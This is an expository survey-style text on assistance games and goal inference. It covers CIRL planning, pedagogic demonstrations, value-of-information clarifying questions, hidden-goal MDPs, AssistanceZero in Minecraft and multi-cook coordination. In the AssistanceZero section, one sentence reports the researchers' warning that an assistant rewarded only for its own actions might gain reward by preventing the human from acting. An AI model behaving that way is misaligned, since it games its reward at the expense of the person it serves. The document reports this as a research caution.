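An imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ can plan for both the human and the assistant. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the human a *decision rule*, which lists an action for every possible objective, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to the true objective, and the coordinator updates its belief after seeing the action. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in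 which the agent can't see the whole state and has to act on its belief about it. The hidden state combines the world's state with θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| possibilities. Every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP with the same total reward, so some optimal assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

The drawback is the number of decision rules. A human with four actions and two possible recipes has 4² = 16 rules, but with ten recipes there are more than a million, and the coordinator has to pair each rule with every action the assistant can take.

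Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle. Planning works backwards from the end of the game, so by the time the program considers what to do now, it has already worked out how the assistant would respond to each human action and what that would be worth under each objective. The human knows θ, so the program can look up the human's best action for each θ instead of trying every rule. Suppose the assistant's plan σ is to take action aᴿ now and then follow the plan v(aᴴ), which depends on what the human does. The value of σ is then

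α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

where the maximum is over the human's actions aᴴ and the sum is over the next states s′. This reduces the work at each step of planning by a factor of order |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, and the solution is still optimal. If the program replaces the maximum with an average over Boltzmann-rational choices, it can also plan for a human who makes mistakes.

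In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the new method cut planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. With six, it took 0.31 seconds.

In the solutions to larger cooking games, the cook does some teaching that nobody programmed in. In one game, a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with the meat. A literal cook who wants soup adds any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich adds meat or bread. In the optimal solution, a cook who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but adding bread would not show which dish the cook wanted. In simulations with various numbers of recipes, teams using this kind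 of solution always made the right dish, while a literal cook with a literal assistant failed up to half the time.

### What one deliberate action reveals

The table compares how much an observer learns on average about the objective from one literal action and from one pedagogic action. The averages are for equally likely candidates and an actor that makes no mistakes.

| Action | Literal actor | Pedagogic actor |
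|---|---|---|
| First step in the airport hall | 0.35 nats | 0.69 nats |
| First ingredient, soup or sandwich | 0.13 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Two paperclips, two staples or one of each | 0.69 nats | 0.96 nats |

With two candidate goals, an action can reveal at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The pedagogic cook and passenger both reach this limit with their first action, which fully identifies their goals. The cook gains more from being pedagogic because a literal cook can act ambiguously in more ways than a literal passenger.

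Choosing actions to reveal the goal helps when the actor has several good actions, or one that is slightly worse than the best but clearer, but it doesn't remove noise. In the kitchen, a step towards the goal is already the clearest action the person can take. If they can't help going the wrong way 20% of the time, the helper still learns at most 0.193 nats per step.

In principle, an actor could use its actions as a code. Ten error-free steps to the left or right can identify any one of 1,024 objectives, even if the steps themselves are unrelated to it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies such purely communicative strategies in a game where the human is still learning which of several options is best. With these strategies, the assistant can learn as well as any method allows, but if it decodes the actions differently from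 how the human encoded them, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

### Choosing demonstrations to teach

*Machine teaching* is the problem of finding the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will reach the right answer. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to objectives that are weighted sums of known features. If an expert takes action a in state s, a can be no worse than any alternative b. This gives an inequality for the weights w,

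w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) lists the features that the expert can expect to collect after taking a. Each inequality excludes half of all possible weights. The weights that satisfy every inequality from the whole policy form the feasible reward set, but most of the inequalities follow from a few others. The teacher drops these redundant ones, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities still missing.

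How much a demonstration reveals can depend heavily on where it starts. In a small grid with white tiles and one grey tile, the expert dislikes all the tiles, and the grey one most. If the expert would have no reason to cross the grey tile anyway, the demonstration doesn't rule out that all the tiles are equally bad. When the expert starts in the top right corner, it has to go around the grey tile, and this single demonstration narrows down the weights as much as the expert's entire policy would.

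On 20 random grids of 81 tiles with eight features, the method needed an average of 17.2 observations. A learner that saw only these chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method tried to shrink the volume of the remaining weights, which is hard to estimate. It stopped after 8.5 observations, when the learner was still wrong in 18.6% of states. It also took nearly three hours, compared with one second for the newer method.

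The number of random observations needed to replace a teacher's chosen ones depends on how many states reveal each inequality. Suppose the learner needs 17 inequalities. A good teacher can show them in 17 observations, however many states reveal each one. If each inequality is visible in only one of the 81 states, finding them all at random takes an average of 279 observations, because the last few are the hardest to find. If each is visible in four states, with no overlap, the average falls to about 70.

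The teacher has to know the objective, plan perfectly and demonstrate without error. The method provides a benchmark for observers that choose their own questions, although they can't use it to choose them. On 100 larger grids, Brown and Niekum found that the best of three strategies for choosing questions came close to the teacher's results. Asking about the least predictable state ended up no better than asking at random.

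A learner that knows it is being taught can also learn from what the teacher left out. Brown and Niekum multiply the usual probability of the demonstrations under a reward R by exp(−λG), where G is how far the demonstrations fall short of the most informative set of the same size for teaching R, and λ is the learner's confidence in the teacher. In one example, tiles in a row are orange, white or black, and a single short demonstration fits several preferences. The learner concludes that orange and black are equally good, because a teacher who preferred black would have started at the far left and walked to the black end. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. However, the simulated teacher used the method that the learner assumed, which is the most favourable case.

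### Do people teach when they show?

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people change their behaviour when somebody will learn from it. They model a person showing a task as picking a trajectory j with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α, where P(R | j) is the probability that a literal observer would assign to the true reward R after seeing j. The larger α is, the more consistently the person picks the clearest trajectory.

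In the first experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half were told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The others had to show its location to a partner, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, Ho and colleagues counted how often people entered from the side that best ruled out the other goals. The people showing a partner did this in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They chose that side more often even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

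In a second experiment with another 60 people, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered over several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group, but earned about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from their trajectories, even though it assumed that they were just doing the task, so an observer can benefit from teaching without knowing about it.

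Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual assistants, one pragmatic and one literal. Overall, the assistants did not clearly differ in success (p = 0.08), but the pragmatic one did better in the hardest task, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic assistant. The experimenters had told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and this may have affected their ratings. Many participants also said they behaved much the same way with both.

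### One round of reasoning about each other

Even with the faster update, planning over beliefs takes too long for an assistant to do while somebody waits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which such planning isn't necessary.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one block left to place. The goal is one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

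A literal person who wants the wide shape always puts their block at the side. One who wants the tall shape chooses the side or the top with equal probability. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is only ⅓, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. So when b is below ⅓, nothing the person does can get them the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. Making the literal person more reliable wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes they never err.

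The remedy has four stages. A literal person acts as if alone, and a literal robot interprets that behaviour. A pedagogic person anticipates how the literal robot will respond, and a pragmatic robot interprets the pedagogic person's actions. The literal robot has to be slightly noisy, because if it always built the tall shape, a person who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer one placement over the other.

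Suppose b = 0.2 and the literal robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The table gives the team's expected score from the two blocks for each shape and placement.

| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic person therefore uses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. The pragmatic robot can work this out, so a block at the side now makes it certain of the wide shape, whatever nonzero prior it gave that shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this *corrigible*, meaning that the person can always correct the robot's expectations with their next action.

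This single round of reasoning provably gives an optimal solution to the whole game if two conditions hold. First, no action may be a best teaching action for more than one goal. Second, using any of these teaching actions must not reduce the team's reward below what it would get if the robot knew the goal from the start. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

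These conditions are demanding. Every goal needs its own action, so someone who can only move in four directions could signal at most four goals. Lazarski and Fisac leave the case where goals share a signal to future work. The proof also assumes perfectly rational players. If the person in the block example chose with β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, as in the kitchen, a block at the side would raise the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to only 36%, and it would still build the tall one. The robot would change its decision only at a β of about 2.7. Lazarski and Fisac's validation consists of calculations for this example, with no human participants.

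### When the observer misjudges the actor

Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a communicative demonstration depends on both sides understanding that the actor means to convey something. If the observer is wrong about this, it may find messages where there are none, or miss the ones that are there. The block example shows what each mistake costs. With b = 0.2 and a person who never errs, the team completes the right shape this often:

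| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time with either person. The pragmatic robot is always right with a pedagogic person, but with a literal person it builds the wrong shape whenever the person wants the tall shape and starts at the side.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) derives the same ranking in general, with the literal robot's performance falling between the pragmatic robot's best and worst cases. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations with a pedagogic human, as the theory predicts, but the literal robot did better with demonstrations from real people who had been asked to teach. The suggested explanation is that people trying to teach are still literal some of the time, which lowers a pragmatic robot's performance more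 than a literal robot's.

In the block example with b = 0.2, the pragmatic robot is better only if the person is pedagogic more than half of the time. This threshold is higher for rarer goals, and at b = 0.01 it is at least 98% of the time.

How much each mistake lowers success depends on the task. Malik and colleagues simulated matched and mismatched pairs in a cooking game with four recipes. When both the cook and the assistant's model of the cook were Boltzmann-rational, wrongly expecting a pedagogic cook to be literal reduced success from 97% to 75%. Wrongly expecting a literal cook to be pedagogic reduced it only from 48% to 41%. The cook's behaviour mattered more than the assistant's expectations, since even an assistant that expected a literal cook did much better with a pedagogic one.

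Lazarski and Fisac respond to the worry about misjudgement by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even if its model of them is wrong. Someone who wants the wide shape can get the pragmatic robot to build it by putting a block at the side, while no action will get the literal robot to build it. This is a good argument if the person knows how the robot will react or has time to find out, but it doesn't help a literal person who meets the robot for the first time and sees it build the wrong shape.

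The robot can also allow for both possibilities by assigning probability q to the person being pedagogic. A block at the side then has probability 1 under the wide shape and (1 − q)/2 under the tall one. With b = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 71%, so it builds that shape. With q = 0.3, the belief rises to only 42% and the robot builds the tall shape. If q is accurate, this robot does at least as well as either of the others, on average. If it uses q = 0.8 for someone who is always literal, it makes the same mistakes as the pragmatic robot and is right only 60% of the time.

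## Can an assistant help before it knows the goal?

In the block game, the wide shape and the tall shape both need a block at the side, so a robot that moved first could put one there without knowing which shape the person wanted. Many tasks include steps like this that are useful under several candidate objectives, and an assistant can take them long before it has identified the right one. Its uncertainty matters only when the candidates require different actions.

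### Tea, coffee or soup

Suppose someone comes into the kitchen for tea, coffee or instant soup, and the helper thinks all three are equally likely. The helper can make only one trip to the cupboards. The table shows how many minutes each action would save the person. Fetching the wrong things wastes time because someone has to put them back.

| Helper's action | Tea | Coffee | Soup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
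| Boil the water | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch the tea things | 3 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Fetch the coffee things | −3 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Fetch the soup things | −3 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The helper should start by boiling the water, which saves two minutes whatever the person wants. It should then fetch the things for the most likely goal only if it gives that goal a probability p above ½. A right guess saves three minutes and a wrong one loses three, so fetching saves 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 minutes on average.

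The helper could also ask, which takes up one minute of the person's time. The *value of a question* is the expected reward of acting after the answer minus the expected reward of acting without it. Here the answer lets the helper fetch the right things and save three minutes, so the value is

3 − max(0, 6p − 3).

This is three minutes as long as p is at most ½. Above that, it equals 6(1 − p), which is the chance of a wrong guess times the six minutes that separate a right guess from a wrong one. It falls to one minute, the cost of asking, at p = 5/6. Above that belief, the helper should fetch the things without asking. If a right guess gains G, a wrong one loses L, and the question costs c, asking stops being worthwhile at p = 1 − c/(G + L). (If c is greater than G, asking is never worthwhile.)

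Instead of asking at once, the helper can watch the person first. Suppose each step the person takes is towards the right cupboard with probability 0.8 and towards each of the other two with probability 0.1. After one step, the helper's belief in that cupboard is 0.8, just below the 5/6 it needs to act without asking. If the second step goes the same way, which happens 66% of the time, the belief rises to 0.97 and the helper can act. Otherwise it asks. Watching for two steps saves 2.54 minutes on average, not counting the delay, while asking at once saves 2. Watching is therefore better if each step delays the helper by less than 0.27 minutes. If the person takes those steps while the helper is filling the kettle, watching adds no delay.

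### Which questions are worth asking

Expected information gain can help an observer choose demonstrations, but it is a poor guide to what an assistant should ask. Suppose the person is equally likely to want the blue mug or the white one. Asking which would provide 0.69 nats of information, but the answer has no value if the assistant isn't going to fetch the mug. If the person is equally likely to want tea, coffee or soup, asking "Is it soup?" provides only 0.64 nats but saves one minute on average. A third of the time the answer is yes and the assistant saves three minutes. Otherwise, tea and coffee remain equally likely and the answer saves no time.

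*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be after each answer. REVOIR asks the question only if the expected reward from asking, minus the burden on the user of reading and answering, is higher than the expected reward from acting immediately.

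The comparison changes if the user can correct a wrong action. In the kitchen example, suppose a wrong guess wastes x minutes, after which the person says what they want and the helper makes a second trip. A guess with p = ⅓ is wrong two times in three, so guessing saves 3 − ⅔x minutes on average, compared with 2 for asking. Guessing is better if x is less than 1.5. It also interrupts the person less often than asking, because they have to speak only when the guess is wrong.

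On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also outperformed an assistant that always asked by roughly six percentage points. In a question-answering test where users could correct the assistant, REVOIR often concluded that asking had no advantage over answering. General-purpose reasoning models adapted less well, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

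Language models simulated the users in these tests, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different user model from the one that simulated the answers. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another.

### The hidden-goal model

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced a model of an assistant that must act without knowing the goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) developed the model further and tested it with people. In a *hidden-goal MDP*, a person picks a goal from a finite list, then takes turns acting with the assistant. The assistant sees the state and the person's actions but not the goal. It also has a model of the person's policy for each goal, and that policy need not be optimal. The person doesn't adapt to what the assistant might infer, unlike the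 human in an assistance game.

Planning the assistant's actions is hard, even though the only hidden part of the problem is a goal that never changes. The best action depends on everything the person has done so far, so a full plan has to cover every possible sequence of their actions. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

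In the 2014 version of the proof, the person secretly picks one of several conditions on a row of switches. The person and the assistant take turns setting switches, and the assistant scores if the secret condition holds at the end. The person sets their switches at random, which reveals nothing about the condition, so the assistant can be sure of scoring only if it can satisfy every condition at once, however the person sets their switches. Finding actions that serve every candidate goal can be extremely hard in general, although boiling the water was an obvious choice for all three goals.

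Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because people's actions usually reveal something about their goals. They also prove a much more encouraging result for assistants that cannot do harm. At each step, the assistant prepares one action for the person, such as by opening a door. The person takes that action if it suits their goal, which saves them some effort, and otherwise ignores it and loses nothing.

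The assistant can keep every goal that fits the person's behaviour so far and prepare the action that suits the most probable group of them. If the person rejects that action, the assistant can rule out every goal in the group. Together, those goals were at least as probable as the ones that remain, because otherwise the assistant would have prepared a different action. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals, so with N equally likely goals the assistant makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

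In the office building with 1,024 rooms and ten forks, an assistant that opens one door at each fork is wrong about five times on average and at most ten times. Even at the first fork, when it knows nothing about the destination, it is right half the time. If the same rooms are arranged along a straight corridor, an observer may need 1,023 steps to identify the destination, but an assistant that always expects the visitor to keep walking makes at most one mistake.

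### The shortcut that never asks

When the assistant can do harm, it has to weigh its actions more carefully. A common shortcut, called QMDP, scores each action a in state s by

Σ P(g) Q_g(s, a),

where the sum is over the goals g, P(g) is the assistant's current belief, and Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible *knowing that the goal is g*. The assistant has to solve only one ordinary planning problem per goal. In effect, it assumes that all its uncertainty will vanish after the next step.

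This assumption makes questions look useless. An assistant that is about to learn the goal anyway gains nothing from an answer, so for every goal, asking is worth the same as waiting, minus the extra penalty for asking. Asking therefore has a lower expected value than waiting, whatever probabilities the assistant assigns to the goals.

Suppose the water in the kitchen is hot, and the penalty is ¼ minute for each step of waiting and still one minute for asking, including the time it takes. The shortcut gives waiting a value of 3 − ¼ = 2.75, because it assumes the helper will know the goal at the next step and fetch the right things. Asking is worth only 3 − 1 = 2. The helper guesses only when 6p − 3 is above 2.75, which requires a belief p of about 0.96. If the person stands still and gives no clue, the helper waits forever, because the shortcut makes the same assumption at every step. REVOIR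 avoids this problem because it compares asking with acting on the helper's current belief, and assumes that new information comes only from answers or corrections.

The shortcut handles shared steps well and tends to keep options open. Suppose one goal has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A fast route is worth 10 under the first goal but makes the second impossible, while a slower one is worth 8 under either. The shortcut takes the slower route because its expected value is 8, compared with 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the fast one. An assistant that pursued a goal picked at random, in proportion to its probability, would take the fast route 60% of the time. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares these two methods in the game of doors, keys and gems, and finds that the shortcut is safer when the best plan for the most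 likely goal would put another goal out of reach. But in the one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, the shortcut failed and picking at random sometimes helped.

Two other approaches don't depend on clues from the person's behaviour. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant that has to act before the person states their objective, which they later do in full in a single message. The assistant's best policy trades off expected reward against its ability to do well under the objectives the person might still name. *AvE* (2020) gives the assistant extra reward for the person's *empowerment*, which is roughly their influence over what happens next. This assistant needs no list of goals, but the empowerment term alone gives it no reason to clear the way to the kettle rather than the fridge.

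Fern and colleagues tested versions of the shortcut with 12 graduate students. In one task, people fetched objects across a grid of 49 rooms while the assistant opened doors for them. The assistant saved them 51 to 55% of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking task with eight recipes, two versions saved 54% and 64%. The version that saved 54% tended to wait until its belief strongly favoured one dish. This was probably because it assumed perfect help later, while the other version assumed the person would finish the dish alone after the assistant's next action.

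In simulations of the door task, searching several steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. The search made little difference in the cooking task. The shortcut therefore worked well where people's actions soon revealed their goals. The assistants in these experiments could not ask questions, although Fern and colleagues suggest that a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle questions.

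### Helping to build a house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with short lists of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Minecraft-based game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

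Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into a planning problem for the assistant alone. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned to avoid placing any. The reward was also very noisy, because it depended on what the human did and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

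Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by preventing the human from acting.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

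- the probability of choosing each assistant action;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each possible next action by the human.

The program chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, samples a human action from the network's prediction, and adds the expected reward. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated, where it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward. After many simulations, it favours the actions the search explored most. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual plans, human actions and rewards.

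The table shows the results for 1,000 games with plans the assistant had never seen. The human was a program trained to imitate people.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well using only its trained network, without search during the game, so the extra computing time for search doesn't explain its advantage. The network needed its memory to combine evidence from the human's earlier actions, and in a separate test, a version without memory built nothing useful on balance.

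### Why so many goals are manageable

If all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were equally likely, identifying one would take about 921 nats of information. The game has roughly 20,000 possible actions, so a single action could provide at most 9.9 nats. The assistant would need to see at least 93 actions, even if each one provided that maximum. Until then it would be useless, since a guess at any one block would be right only a tenth of the time.

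The plans in the game come from houses that people built in an earlier study. Real houses have straight walls, level floors and matching roofs, so a few blocks of a wall reveal a lot about the rest of it. Some work needs even less information. When the human outlines the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, also expected players' requests to be concentrated on a tiny fraction of what is possible, so that an assistant could be useful by handling only the common ones.

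The reward also helps because it is a sum over separate blocks. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some location, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like. The assistant can therefore score its actions with 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for every possible house. Separate probabilities can lose information when beliefs are linked, as with the milk and sugar on the tray. AssistanceZero reduces this problem by recomputing the probabilities from the whole history after each action, so a broken block in one part of a wall can change its predictions for the rest.

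### The model of the human

The assistant learns what people's actions mean from the simulated human it trains with. Lazarski and Fisac point out that its beliefs depend on the simulated human's entire policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses as efficiently as possible, one of them with some randomness that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real people's actions badly and built too quickly, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that imitated recorded games predicted actions much better but built too slowly, finishing about 40% in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The best compromise combined imitation with search. It finished 75% in ten minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation did. The recordings came from only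 five people and 18 games.

Assistants trained with the two efficient builders did worst when paired with the other models, so the usual Boltzmann assumption was a poor basis for assistance in this game. Assistants trained with the combined model were generally the best. With that model in the human's role, AssistanceZero reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers fine-tune language models on example answers, reduced it only to 241.

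Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. The assistant couldn't ask questions, but people's reactions to a misplaced block could give it similar information.

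This is good evidence that an assistant can help real people without a list of goals to choose from, at least in a game where a wrong block is easy to remove. The sample is small, and all the houses came from the same collection as the training plans. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, with another language model playing the user, but they haven't tested this.

### Learning to work together

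AssistanceZero's results are experimental and come without a guarantee. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove a guarantee for a simpler game that the same human and assistant play for T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but it can't depend on how the pair has played. The two start with no agreement about what the human's actions mean.

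Suppose the person puts out either a mug or a bowl, and the helper responds with tea, coffee or soup. Either container can hold any of the three, and the pair earns 1 point each time the person gets what they want. Over ten rounds, the person wants tea five times, coffee three times and soup twice. Two containers can't signal three preferences, so the best fixed arrangement uses one to ask for tea and the other to ask for coffee. This earns 8 points, missing only the two rounds when the person wants soup.

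This small game has 72 possible pairs of policies, but with ten preferences and ten actions for each player there are 10²⁰. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them all by treating the assistant's policy as a set of signal-response pairs, with one response per signal. Given this set, the human simply picks the pair that is best for the current preference. The value of a set S under preference θ is therefore the highest reward r that any of its pairs offers:

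V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), where the maximum is over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴬ) in S.

This function is *submodular*, which means adding a pair never helps more when the set already contains other pairs. "Bowl means tea" earns 5 on its own but adds nothing if the mug already means tea. In that case, "bowl means coffee" adds 3.

Efficient methods can approximately maximise functions like this. The one they use allows fractional policies, such as responding to the mug with tea 60% of the time. It improves these policies gradually, then rounds them to definite responses. Rounding can lose some value. Suppose each of n signals has a 1/n chance of getting the response the person wants. Under the fractional score, this is complete success, but after rounding, the chance that at least one signal works is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. That is 75% for two signals and never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

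The algorithms therefore guarantee 63% of what the best fixed arrangement would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as T grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The guarantee can still be weak. In the mug and bowl example, 63% of 8 is 5.1, barely more than the 5 the pair would earn if the helper always made tea.

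The two players also have to settle on the same arrangement while learning separately. The human's algorithm works out a good arrangement for both players and changes it rarely. The assistant learns from experience which response to each signal brings the most reward, and adapts when the human's arrangement changes. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code for the human to announce a new arrangement, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

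These results are theorems without experiments, and the guarantees can require many rounds to be useful. The bound for players with a shared code includes a term proportional to √T times the product of the numbers of human and assistant actions. With ten actions each and a constant of 1, this term exceeds the total possible reward until T reaches 10,000. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, and the human has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do. Each round consists of one action and one response, so the guarantee doesn't cover tasks like building a house, where one goal stays fixed over hundreds of actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case open, along with games in which the assistant also has private information.

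## How do several agents infer one another's goals, and what does agreement cost?

When two people cook together, each infers what the other is about to do from their movements, while giving the other new evidence by moving. Cooks who share a recipe want the same result, but drivers at a junction may not. In that case, a driver's actions depend on what they expect the other driver to do as well as on where they want to go.

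### Who is chopping the tomato?

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies simulated cooks who know the recipe but can't talk to each other. To make a salad, they have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. They all know the final goal, so each cook only has to infer who is working on which subtask.

Their method, Bayesian Delegation, treats every *allocation* of cooks to subtasks as a candidate. Two cooks with two available subtasks have four allocations, because they can split up in two ways or work together on either subtask. Three cooks with four subtasks have 4³ = 64. Each cook updates its belief by Bayes' rule,

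P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(aᵢ | s, subtask of cook i),

where the product runs over all cooks and all time steps, and each cook is Boltzmann-rational in pursuing its subtask. The prior rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that take little time. It starts afresh whenever somebody finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible.

Suppose the tomato is on the left and the lettuce on the right, all four allocations are equally likely, and each cook steps toward their ingredient 80% of the time. Anna steps left and Ben steps right. The probability that Anna is going for the tomato and Ben the lettuce is now 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. After a second pair of steps like this, it is 89%.

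Each cook then does its own part of the most probable allocation. It bases its belief about the allocation only on what every cook can see, ignoring its own intentions. This discards information, but it lets cooks with the same prior reach nearly the same belief without communicating. Cooks on different subtasks predict each other's movements and plan around them. When two cooks share a subtask, each plans as if a single planner controlled them both, which lets them find strategies such as passing food across a counter.

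The table shows the average number of steps that teams needed in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100.

| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updating from an even prior | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| No sharing of subtasks | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each cook does its own quickest subtask | 71.1 | 75.9 |

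With two cooks, most of the advantage comes from the prior. Removing the updates adds about 2 steps, while replacing the prior with a uniform one adds 15. Updating matters more with three cooks, and for recipes whose steps can be done in several orders. Cooks that never updated sometimes got stuck when two of them held ingredients that had to be combined and neither put theirs down.

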